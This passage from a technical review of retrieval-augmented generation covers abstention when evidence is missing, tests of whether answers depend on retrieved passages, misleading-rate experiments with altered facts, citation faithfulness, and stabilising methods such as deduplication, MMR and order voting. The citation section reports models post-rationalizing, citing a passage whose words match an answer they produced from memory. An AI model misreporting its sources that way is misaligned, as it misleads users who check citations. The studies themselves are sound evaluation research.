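| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.4 points |

Qwen3-0.6B seems slightly more careful than Qwen3-4B on the insufficient cases alone, but it is much worse at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence. Larger models generally do better, though Qwen3-32B still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored highly on abstention but also tended to abstain when it had enough information.

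Chen and colleagues also asked a frontier model whether the evidence was sufficient, instead of asking it to answer the question. Given sufficient and insufficient evidence for related cases, the model rated the sufficient version higher 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So even a strong model misses many gaps in the evidence when judging sufficiency is its only task.

Deleting a passage can make such a test too easy because it also shortens the prompt. On the IIRC question set, choosing the version with more passages identified the sufficient evidence 89.1% of the time, so a model that abstains after a deletion may be reacting to the amount of text. Replacing the passage avoids this problem, but the replacement has to resemble the original. In the HotpotQA cases of Chen and colleagues, measuring how well the passages covered the question's important words picked the sufficient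 version 94.1% of the time.

Other tests suggest that missing context is an unusually hard case. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), models correctly handled 17% to 42% of questions that were unanswerable because context was missing, compared with 64% to 72% of questions whose answer nobody knows. In a fact-checking competition described in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little or conflicting evidence.

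Setiawan's results are very different when the evidence is wrong instead of missing. In this condition, one gold passage had its answer replaced by a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages didn't contain the answer. With the same instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and between 13.6% and 74.3% depending on the model and question set. Of these replies, 63% contained the planted answer and 3% gave the correct one.

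Setiawan sets a demanding standard by treating every answer in this condition as a failure. The edited passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and a reader who doesn't already know the fact can't tell that it is wrong. The result reflects the limits of the instruction more than carelessness. The instruction asks the model to check whether there is enough evidence, not whether the evidence is true, so a sentence that has lost its exception would also pass.

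### Questions with only some parts covered

A user may ask a question with several parts when the retrieved text covers only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with five three-part questions on topics such as visas and university admission. The reference text covered one, two or all three parts, which gave 30 cases. Each model answered every case five times.

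Without extra instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling them to answer only from the text and to say which parts it didn't cover, these rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the text did cover, while Claude never did. These results are far better than most in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The gaps were probably easier to see because each missing part was a separate question with its own subject, rather than a link between two facts.

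The main remaining error was that the models dropped qualifiers. In one case, the source text was that "most programmes" require a score of 6.5 in an English test, but the reply gave 6.5 as the score needed, without "most". In another, "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". The generator can therefore omit a qualifier even when the passage boundary, the packing and the input limit have not removed it.

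It is uncertain how often replies add claims, because judges disagree about what counts as one. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the replies given under the stricter instruction and found an added claim, usually a strengthened one, in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same replies and found 17% and 19%, respectively. Mohammadi marked 30 parts by hand without seeing either model's verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and Sonnet on 22.

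## Do these tests show that an answer depends on the retrieved text?

An answer that stays the same when passages are shuffled or copied may not depend on them, because a model that ignored the passages would give its closed-book answer each time. To test for dependence, an experimenter also has to remove or alter the facts in the passages and see whether the answer changes.

### Harmless and meaningful changes

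Shuffling passages or adding a copy is a harmless change, since the same facts still support the same answer. Removing the gold passage or altering the fact in it is a meaningful change. Reliance is the degree to which an answer responds to meaningful changes. Testing one question in both ways gives four possible results:

| | Removing or altering the evidence changes the answer | Removing or altering the evidence doesn't change the answer |
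|---|---|---|
| Shuffles and copies don't change the answer | The answer depends on the facts in the passages | The model is using memory or guessing, or other passages support the same answer |
| Shuffles and copies change the answer | The passages matter, but so does their arrangement, or the model's replies vary anyway | The arrangement affects the answer more than the facts do |

In the observatory example, suppose a model names Ines Calder as director whatever the order of the five passages. The experimenter then removes passages A and C, the two that mention her. If the model switches to Tomas Reeve, its original answer depended on those passages. If it still names Calder, it probably learned of her appointment in training. That answer is right, but the same model might still name Calder when given a 2026 page that announces her successor.

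Altering a fact usually gives stronger evidence than removing it. After a removal, many different replies would count as a change, including some caused by ordinary variation between runs. If the experimenter instead changes Calder's name to the invented "Nora Feld" in A and C, and the model names Feld, the name almost certainly came from the passages, because the model couldn't have learned it in training.

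Separate averages for shuffling and removal aren't enough to fill in the table. If shuffling leaves 80% of answers unchanged and removal changes 60%, the share of answers that pass both tests could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The experimenter has to run both tests on the same questions and count how many answers show each combination of results.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating a passage

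In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) made both kinds of change. They gave Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 five passages per question and told the models to answer only from these. Each model also had to list the passages it had used and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Jain and Vedam then picked one target passage, preferably a gold passage that the model had listed, and ran the question three more times, once with the target removed, once with it replaced by a related passage that didn't support the answer, and once with a second copy of it added.

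The questions came from HotpotQA and a similar set called 2WikiMultihopQA. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and question set | Questions | Original | Target removed | Target replaced | Target duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 200 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 100 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 100 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

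On average, the models seem to have relied on the evidence, since removing or replacing it did a lot of harm and copies made little difference. A separate control run on 200 HotpotQA questions supports this. Qwen-3 8B answered 58% correctly with the passages and 22% without any, a difference of 36 points. Removing a single passage lowered accuracy by 30 points.

Many answers still didn't depend on the target, which the average doesn't show. On HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B answered 117 of 200 questions correctly before the target was removed and 57 afterward. It lost at least 60 of its original correct answers but may have kept up to 57. The model may have known those answers, found them in another passage, or guessed correctly.

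The model may have known some of the lost answers. Asked for the population of the county around Brown State Fishing Lake, Qwen-3 8B correctly answered 9,984 with the target passage, but answered "Unknown" without it. "Unknown" was the right response because the model was instructed to use only the passages. In the run without retrieval, it was instructed to answer from its own knowledge. The scores with and without retrieval therefore come from different instructions as well as different evidence.

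GPT-5.2 lost a smaller share of its correct answers, perhaps because it could produce more of them without retrieval. This is a guess, because Jain and Vedam ran the no-retrieval control only on Qwen-3 8B.

Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on about 99 questions was 35.4% whether the replacement passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the target. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that near-misses mislead models more than random text does, because the replacement also removed the target, and abstentions and confidently wrong names both count as wrong. A similar passage could have turned many abstentions into false answers without changing the score.

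Jain and Vedam argue that copies aren't entirely neutral, because they can change the model's behaviour while the answer stays the same. Their measure of this change is

D = 0.5 × (change in the listed passages) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (change in confidence)

The first term ranges from 0, when the model lists the same passages in both runs, to 1, when the lists share none. For Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, D averaged 0.07 after duplication and 0.63 after removal. In one case, adding a copy lowered the model's stated confidence in a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.5.

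The evidence that copies have a real effect is weak. D can't be negative, so its average will be above zero if any replies vary, and the comparison needs a repeated run on an unchanged prompt as a baseline. D is also high after removal partly because of how it is calculated. If the model listed only the target before removal, it can't list the target afterwards, which adds 0.5 to D even if the answer and confidence stay the same.

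### When either of two passages is enough

Removing one passage at a time can make essential evidence look useless. Passages A and C both name Calder, so a model can still answer correctly when either one is removed. Each passage then appears to contribute nothing, although removing both would change the answer to Reeve.

Researchers call this method leave-one-out attribution. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the score of a passage as the fall in the log probability of the model's original response when the passage is missing:

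score of passage i = log p(response | question, all passages) − log p(response | question, all passages except i)

Measuring probabilities is more sensitive than counting changed answers. If removing A lowers the probability of "Ines Calder" from 0.98 to 0.70, the reply will probably stay the same, but A scores 0.34. Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem of backups, though. With C still in the prompt, the probability might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, and A would score 0.01.

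Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by testing each passage in combination with every possible set of the others. Let v(S) be 1 if the model answers correctly with the set of passages S and 0 if it doesn't. For n passages, the Shapley value of passage i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that don't contain i

Using these weights is equivalent to adding the passages one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes when added. With only A and C, there are two orders. In each, the first passage makes the answer correct and the second adds nothing, so each passage scores one half. Three interchangeable passages would each score one third.

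A Shapley value of one half doesn't reveal whether a passage is a backup or indispensable, however. The question about the telescope's age when Calder took office needs both A and E, and these two also score one half each, since whichever arrives second completes the answer. Comparing single and joint removals separates the cases:

| Relation between the passages | Remove one | Remove both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
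|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer stays | Answer lost | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed | Answer lost | Answer lost | 1 | 1/2 |

Jain and Vedam made this comparison on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had returned at least two gold passages. Removing one passage lowered the average F1 score by 0.205 or 0.186, depending on which was removed, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. On seven questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. This pattern matches the first row of the table, where either passage is enough, perhaps together with something the model already knows. In one example, the model could identify a book series from either of two articles and named the wrong series only when both were missing. Jain and Vedam instead describe such pairs as complementary and suggest that the passages are jointly necessary.

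With so few questions, the true share of such cases could plausibly be between 7% and 26%. It is probably higher in collections with more repetition, such as the company financial reports mentioned earlier, so removing one passage at a time would be an especially poor test there.

The main drawback of Shapley values is the number of model runs they need. Leave-one-out scores for n passages need n + 1 runs, while exact Shapley values need a run for every subset, which means 32 runs for five passages, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* averages over all permutations of the retrieved documents and acknowledges that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents. An experimenter can instead estimate the values by sampling some of the orders. A hundred random orders of twenty passages would take at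 most about 2,000 runs.

*MaxShapley* (2025) simplifies the calculation by counting only the best-supporting source for each key point in an answer. Suppose two passages support the same point with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. They share credit for the first 0.6 equally, and the stronger passage gets the remaining 0.3, so their final values are 0.6 and 0.3. Calculating these values takes little more than sorting the sources by strength. The method wouldn't suit the question about the telescope's age if the answer counted as one point, because neither of that question's passages supports the answer alone.

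All of these methods change more than the evidence. Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and moves the later passages up, as Jain and Vedam note. Shapley values average a passage's influence over sets of passages, including many that a real search would hardly ever return, such as the outdated passage B on its own. This average may differ from the passage's influence in the prompt that produced the user's answer.

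### RAG-Stress: altering one fact

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered a fact instead of removing it. They first asked each model a question without passages. They then asked the same question with passages in which they had changed only one statement, so that it supported a chosen wrong answer of the same type, such as a different city.

Their main measure, the misleading rate, uses only questions that the model had answered correctly without passages:

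misleading rate = questions on which the model now gives the chosen wrong answer / questions it answered correctly without passages

The restriction excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Counting only replies that give the chosen wrong answer also excludes most accidental errors. In a separate check on two models, that answer appeared in at most 0.3% of replies when the passages were unedited, so if it appears after an edit, that is good evidence that the model took it from the text.

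Each model answered under two instructions. The documents-first instruction required it to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The knowledge-first instruction allowed it to use the documents but required it to prefer its own knowledge when they contradicted well-known facts. In one example, a model answered "Tomb Raider" both without passages and under the knowledge-first instruction, but switched to "Uncharted", the answer in the edited text, under the documents-first instruction.

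The team tested fifteen systems on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA, another set of quiz questions. Seven were large models available through commercial services, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were search agents, models that reinforcement learning had trained to run their own searches. The average misleading rates in percent were:

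| Systems | Instruction | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | Documents first | 21.9 | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| Large models | Knowledge first | 9.8 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Open models | Documents first | 37.0 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Open models | Knowledge first | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| Search agents | Documents first | 48.0 | 49.9 | 45.5 |
| Search agents | Knowledge first | 37.6 | 40.0 | 35.5 |

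The documents-first instruction raised the rate for every system in every comparison. The average increase across the fifteen systems was 10.9 points on SearchQA, 11.8 on TriviaQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA. An increase was expected, since the instruction asks for this behaviour, but its size shows how many correct answers one sentence in the prompt can put at risk.

With unedited passages, the instruction made almost no difference to average accuracy. The large models answered about 90% of TriviaQA questions correctly under both versions. When memory and documents agree, a model gives the same answer whichever it uses, so a test on unedited passages can't show which one it used.

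Several checks supported these results. Documents-first instructions also raised the misleading rate of all fifteen systems on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. Two rewordings of each instruction gave similar gaps. Human reviewers judged that 88.1% of 1,000 sampled edits were fluent, supported the wrong answer, preserved the original relation and didn't leak the right answer. Leaving out the faulty edits increased the average gap from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

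The low rates of altered answers are as striking as the high ones when judging reliance on the retrieved text. The large models were told to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, but they gave the altered answer to only about one TriviaQA question in five. They may have rejected the edit, but other passages in the prompt may also have supported the original answer.

A second experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B 500 TriviaQA questions, each with the target passage and three passages from other questions that contained neither answer. With documents-first instructions, the misleading rates were 64.5% for Llama and 63.8% for Qwen, compared with 38.3% and 33.5% in the main test. The missing support may not account for the whole difference, because the questions were a selected sample and the models ran in compressed 4-bit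 form.

### The position of the altered statement

Zhou and colleagues also moved the altered statement within its passage while keeping the passages themselves in the same order. With documents-first instructions, the misleading rates in percent, averaged over all fifteen systems, were:

| Question set | Statement at the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
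| HotpotQA | 35.8 | 32.8 | 41.3 |
| SearchQA | 29.3 | 26.9 | 35.0 |

The averages followed the same order with knowledge-first instructions, but individual systems differed. On TriviaQA, for example, GPT-5.6 had documents-first rates of 20.4%, 20.7% and 19.9%.

Only the effect of the end position has good statistical support. In a check of two models on 300 questions, the documents-first rate was about 10 points higher when the statement came at the end than when it came in the middle, and about 7 points higher than when it came at the beginning. The difference between the beginning and the middle could be due to chance, as could all the differences under the knowledge-first instruction.

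It is unclear why the end matters more. Rearranging the sentences may also make the text less natural. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a sentence about "the first building" can come before the sentence that names the institute the building belongs to. Even so, the effect is a reason to vary the position of an altered fact. A test that always puts the fact at the end will probably find more reliance on the retrieved text than one that always puts it in the middle.

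### What the misleading rates can't compare

Misleading rates don't rank models fairly, because each model's rate is measured only on the questions it answered correctly without passages. In the 500-question experiment, Llama-3-8B had 338 such questions and Qwen3-8B had 259. The documents-first instruction raised Llama's misleading rate by 14.0 points and Qwen's by 9.7, a gap of 4.3 points. On the 232 questions that both models had answered correctly, the increases were 17.7 and 9.9 points, a gap of 7.8.

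A correct closed-book answer also doesn't prove that the model had learned the fact. On the English medical questions, which are multiple choice, Llama-3-8B got 58.3% right without passages. If each question had four options, a model that had learned 44% of the answers and chose at random on the rest would score about the same. Roughly a quarter of its correct answers would be correct by chance, and following the passage on those questions wouldn't override anything it had learned. Asking each closed-book question several times with the options in different orders would remove many of these cases.

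Zhou and colleagues also fixed the evidence by turning off live search, so the search agents couldn't look for a second source as they might in normal use. The agents' high rates suggest that they tend to follow whatever text they receive. But the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning caused this, because it didn't compare each agent with the same model before that training.

### Following the evidence and being right

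A model that follows its evidence will repeat the errors in it. *RAG-Stress* always counts following the document as a failure, because the document is always wrong and the model has always just answered correctly from memory. In the observatory example, a model whose training ended in 2022 would answer "Reeve" from memory and would need passage A to correct it. Resisting documents would give this model a low misleading rate in *RAG-Stress*, but here it would leave the model with an outdated answer.

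The best policy depends on which source is more often right when they disagree. Let d be the share of disagreements in which the document is right and m the share in which the model's memory is right. If the model follows the document in a share f of cases, regardless of which source is right, then

accuracy when they disagree = f × d + (1 − f) × m

When a model's own answer disagrees with a company's current internal documents, the documents might be right 85% of the time (d = 0.85) and the model's answer 10% of the time (m = 0.10). A model that follows the documents in 80% of disagreements would then be right in 70% of them, and one that follows the documents in half would be right in 47.5%. In *RAG-Stress*, the documents are always wrong and the model's own answer is always right (d = 0, m = 1), so the model that follows the documents less often ranks higher.

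A model that could determine which source to rely on could do better than any fixed policy, but a wrong passage, like those in Setiawan's experiment, may contain no sign of its error. The designer usually has more information than the model about how reliable a collection is, which is a good reason to set the policy in the instructions.

The stricter instruction led to more harmful changes and did not demonstrably help models correct their own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested for such corrections in the 500-question experiment, using questions that the models had got wrong without passages. With unedited passages, Llama-3-8B answered 72.4% of these correctly under the knowledge-first instruction and 70.4% under the documents-first one. Qwen3-8B scored 72.9% and 73.0%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant.

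This result may not apply to outdated knowledge. When a model doesn't know an answer, it has no prior belief to conflict with the passage, so both instructions should work equally well. The documents-first version should help most when a model is confident of a fact that has since changed. Quiz questions rarely involve such facts, so the experiment is probably weak evidence about a system whose purpose is to supply new information. Testing this would require questions whose answers changed on a known date and a model trained before that date.

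Some users may also want the model to follow a document that is wrong. A bank employee who asks what the current policy document states should get the document's content, even if it contains an obvious error, but a customer who asks what fee the bank will actually charge should not get an answer that repeats the error. These two kinds of question need separate accuracy scores. The model has no memory of invented facts, such as those in the tests by Ross and colleagues, so using them avoids a conflict between memory and document but can't show how the model would resolve one.

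### Citations and the source of an answer

Many RAG systems add a citation to each statement, but these citations don't prove that the answer depends on the retrieved text. A model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer first and then looks for a passage to cite. If a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, its citation to a passage that confirms this may be correct without being faithful, and a reader who checks the passage will find nothing wrong.

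Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on Natural Questions. They took a short phrase from one of its cited answers, appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else.

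Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control without the planted words. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they appended four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

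The control shows that one version of the test is easy to misread. When words were planted in a passage that the model had already cited for another statement, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, it did so 100% of the time, because the passages had been chosen for having been cited. When only citations attached to the relevant statement were counted, the planted words accounted for 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for such passages may be too high for the same reason, depending on how strictly they matched citations to statements.

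For passages the model hadn't cited, the planted words moved 14.0% of citations on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but pooling their counts gives 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

This rate is far below the 57% for Command R+, and differences in scoring can't explain the whole gap. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer raises the Natural Questions figure only to 17.8%. Wallat and colleagues also seem to have counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase. At least 60% of Qwen's answers contained the phrases even when they hadn't been planted, so a similar restriction would probably raise Qwen's rate to no more than about 30%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, prompts and choice of phrases.

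Neither experiment measures the share of citations that are unfaithful. A citation that moves after the planting may have been faithful before it, since the model may have used the article about Ledger in its first answer, and a citation that stays put may be unfaithful if the answer came from the model's training rather than the passage. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the planted words are in the passage, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiments do show that a model can cite a passage because its words match the statement, even when the passage doesn't support it.

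Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. Two of the agents had about the same rates as the original model. The third was slightly worse on all four question sets, but only the 3-point increase on the web texts was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more, but not one of two or three. As in *RAG-Stress*, the agents couldn't run their own searches.

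Removing or altering the cited passage tests faithfulness more directly. One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions is that if the relevant information in a cited passage changes, the model should change its statement or draw on another source. *CUE-R* offers some indirect evidence. It mostly removed passages the model claimed to have used, and Qwen-3 8B lost at least half of its correct answers on HotpotQA when they were removed, so the model's lists of the passages it used were not arbitrary. Showing how accurate the lists were would require a comparison with removing unlisted passages.

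A citation can also lack support in the source document if the system summarizes the retrieved passages to save space and the model then cites the summary. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one such system on ASQA. According to an automatic checker, the summaries supported 86% of the citations, but the matching parts of the original documents supported only 12%. Selecting sentences from the documents instead of summarizing them gave 43% to 49%. These figures are uncertain because the same checker both located the matching text and judged the support, and Mody didn't calibrate it against human judgments.

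## Which changes make answers more stable, and what do they cost?

A good fix must stop harmless changes from altering the answer but still let the answer change when the facts in the passages change. Published tests mostly measure only the first effect.

### Deleting duplicates from the index

Deduplication deletes repeated passages, usually while a program is building the index. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* compares four existing kinds of filter:

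- An exact filter deletes a passage if it matches a stored one apart from capitals and spacing.
- A lexical filter deletes a passage if it shares most of its short character strings with a stored one.
- An embedding filter deletes a passage if its vector is very similar to a stored one.
- An entity filter deletes a passage if it mentions exactly the same people, places, dates and other named things as a stored one.

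In the observatory example, the exact filter would keep passage C, the reworded repeat of A, while the entity filter would delete it. The entity filter would keep both A and the outdated B because they name different people. But it would treat "Ines Calder left the Velmora Observatory in March 2024" as a duplicate of A because both mention the same person, place and date.

The embedding filter is the most likely to treat A and B as duplicates, because their wording is almost identical. These filters compare each new passage with those already stored, so the document that arrives first survives. B, the 2021 staff page, was stored first, so the filter would delete A, the 2025 page. No later search could find A, and the system would name Tomas Reeve with nothing in the prompt to contradict that answer. Deduplication is therefore dangerous whenever a document is updated by changing a few words.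 A safer filter would check names, numbers, dates and versions before deleting anything. Keeping only the newest version isn't enough, because the system needs B to answer questions about 2021.

The threshold also matters, because a filter with the main experiment's cutoff of 0.8 could delete a ten-sentence passage that contained one new sentence. The paper measured similarity for pairs of passages with a known overlap. When 90% of the sentences were paraphrases and 10% were unrelated, the average cosine similarity was 0.864, which is above that cutoff. This is a rough guide, since the test used only two pairs of topics.

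The paper's own filter uses a slower model that reads the new passage together with each of its five nearest stored neighbours, and the filter then decides by majority vote. On SQuAD, the filter deleted 9.75% of passages and shrank the index from 30.6 to 27.1 megabytes. Building the index took 51 seconds instead of 32, and recall fell from 71.4% to 70.0%.

Many of the deleted passages may not have been duplicates. The filter removed only 4.8% of passages when neighbouring ones deliberately overlapped, but 13.0% when the text was split at paragraph and sentence breaks and 15.6% when sentences were grouped by topic. One of the filter's scores also seems to be backwards. As written, the formula measures how much of the stored passage the new one explains, but the decision to delete depends on how much of the new passage is already in the stored one. If the software follows the formula, a new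 passage that repeats an old one and adds an exception could be scored as redundant.

*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* reports a larger reduction in index size, about 25% to 36% with entity filters, while retrieval quality stayed close to the original. Both papers measured retrieval, not answers. Losing a few updated facts would also barely change an average over many questions.

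### Choosing different passages for each question

A system can instead keep every passage in the index and avoid repeats when it fills the prompt. Maximal marginal relevance, a standard rule for this, picks passages one at a time. It gives each remaining passage d the score

MMR(d) = λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s), with the maximum taken over the passages s already chosen

Here sim(d, q) is the passage's similarity to the question, and the second term penalizes the passage for resembling one already in the prompt. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 1 gives the ordinary ranking.

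Suppose the rule has already chosen A. With invented similarities between the passages, the scores for second place are:

| Passage | Similarity to question | Similarity to A | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (outdated) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.466 | −0.065 |
| C (repeat) | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.438 | −0.090 |
| D (visiting hours) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.402 | 0.045 |
| E (telescope) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.388 | 0.055 |

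The rule picks B at λ = 0.8 and E at λ = 0.5. Choosing E would help with the question about the telescope's age, which needs both A and E, and it keeps the outdated name out of the prompt.

But if a small score change puts B first, the rule penalizes A for resembling B. At λ = 0.5, A then scores −0.06 and E again takes second place. With k = 2, Reeve is the only name in the prompt. The rule penalizes corrections and repeats alike because both resemble a passage already selected.

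The rule adds little computation, since it only compares the few candidates the search returns. The selection method of Guo and colleagues, which uses a similar penalty, lost less accuracy than plain retrieval when they filled the index with repeats.

A language model can also filter the passages before it answers. Cao and colleagues had each model pick out the relevant passages and then answer from those alone, but this didn't make the models more robust. They attribute this to the distractors in real search results, which are hard to recognize, unlike the artificial noise used in earlier tests of the idea. A model that mistakes a distractor for good evidence when answering will probably make the same mistake when filtering.

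### Drafting an answer first

Cao and colleagues also had each model write a closed-book answer, then added this draft to the prompt with the passages. Of their two alternatives to ordinary prompting, only this one consistently raised robustness. It requires one extra run with a short prompt.

They suggest that the draft acts as an anchor that makes answers vary less. But in some cases the draft also lowered the best accuracy a model reached at any number of passages, so part of the stability came from using the passages less. This is a serious drawback when the model's knowledge is out of date. If the draft is "Tomas Reeve", it adds another mention of the wrong name that passage B supports. The no-degradation rate can't detect this, because a question the model answered wrongly without passages always gets full marks.

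When given passages, Mistral-Large lost its correct closed-book answer on about 14% of the questions. Cao and colleagues calculated that keeping every correct closed-book answer would raise accuracy by about 12 points for both Mistral-Large and o3-mini. This is an upper limit because the calculation uses the answer key to decide when to keep the closed-book answer.

### Voting over several orders

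Another option is to run the model on the same passages in several orders and return the most common answer. Suppose the gold passage stays first and the model answers wrongly in 3 of the 24 orders of the other four. A single random order gives a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. A majority vote over three different random orders is wrong only if at least two of them are among those 3, which happens 3.2% of the time.

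The same arithmetic lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If only 3 of the 24 orders give the right answer, voting reduces the chance of a correct answer from 12.5% to 3.2%. Voting therefore makes answers more consistent, but it improves overall accuracy only if the questions the model gets right in most orders outnumber those it gets wrong in most orders.

Cao and colleagues found a large gain from choosing the best answer across their three orders, but they again used the answer key to choose it. The gain would be smaller with a real vote, which has no answer key.

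Voting should preserve the model's response to altered facts, since every run uses the same evidence and the model is unchanged. If the runs disagree, the system could abstain or search again. Voting over three orders takes about three times as much computing as a single run, although the runs can happen in parallel.

### Designs in which order matters less

A design can also guarantee that passage order doesn't affect the answer. The original system of Lewis and colleagues did this by calculating an answer's probability from each passage separately and adding the results. But a model that gets one passage at a time can't combine A and E to work out the telescope's age.

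To process all the passages together without an order, a transformer has to remove both sources of order described earlier. It can do this by giving every passage the same starting position and stopping the tokens of one passage from using information from another. The question's tokens come afterwards and can still use all the passages. *Stable-RAG* lists Set-LLM, a permutation-invariant model by Egressy and Stühmer, among the methods that change position encodings. Such changes require access to the model's internals, so a customer of a commercial service can't make them. An invariant model also doesn't necessarily rely on its passages, because a model that ignores them all is invariant too.

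ReFilter removes the passages from the prompt altogether. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, use a separate encoder to turn each passage into a list of token vectors. A gate then gives each vector a weight between 0 and 1, based on the vector c(j) and the generator's current state h:

gate(j) = σ(w · [c(j); h] + a)

The brackets join the two vectors end to end, w and a are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. ReFilter adds the weighted vectors together and puts the result into the generator's state:

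new state = old state + α · normalized Σ μ(j) · gate(j) · c(j), summed over all retrieved tokens j

The sum depends on passage order only because of μ(j), a learned weight for each slot. Shuffling the passages gives their tokens different slot weights, which can change the answer. The weights may still be worth keeping, because removing what the paper calls the token mask, which seems to mean these weights, lowered average F1 for one small model from 25.2 to 22.2.

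In the shuffle test, ReFilter's scores fell only slightly for all four generators, while standard RAG's fell more. ReFilter's scores also fell the least when Chen and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the retrieved text with unrelated medical articles. These distractors were easy, so the test doesn't show whether the gate can separate A from B.

A small drop could also mean that the passages contributed little in the first place. The table gives average F1 on four question sets. The last two columns differ in whether ReFilter had trained on general data or on each test's own kind of questions:

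| Generator | No passages | Standard RAG | ReFilter, general training | ReFilter, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.9 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.3 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 37.1 |

With general training, ReFilter beat standard RAG by about three points on two models and did slightly worse on the other two. With the largest model, it scored less than one point above the closed-book result. Answers that depend so little on the passages can easily stay stable when the passages change. This explains stability less well for the two Llama models, which gained about five points from retrieval.

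ReFilter took 280 milliseconds per question when answering questions one at a time, compared with 212 for standard RAG. In batches of 64, ReFilter was faster than standard RAG, at 129 milliseconds compared with 159. It also needed 675 megabytes to store the token vectors.

### Stable-RAG's training method

*Stable-RAG* uses the different answers a model gives under different orders as training material. For each training question, the method works as follows:

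1. It runs the generator on all 120 orders of the top five passages and saves the hidden state of the last prompt token from the final layer.
2. It groups similar states with spectral clustering, a method that treats the states as points in a network and cuts the network where the links are weakest. The data determine the number of groups, with a minimum of two.
3. It takes the state nearest the centre of each group and has the model write an answer from it. A question with four groups therefore needs four written answers instead of 120.
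4. It compares these answers with the reference and builds a pair consisting of a preferred answer and a rejected one.
5. It trains the model on the pairs.

The pairs depend on how the model did:

| Answers across the orders | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Not used for training | Not used for training |
| Some correct, some wrong | Most frequent correct answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
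| All wrong, and no passage has the answer | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, but a passage has the answer | Reference answer | "I don't know" |

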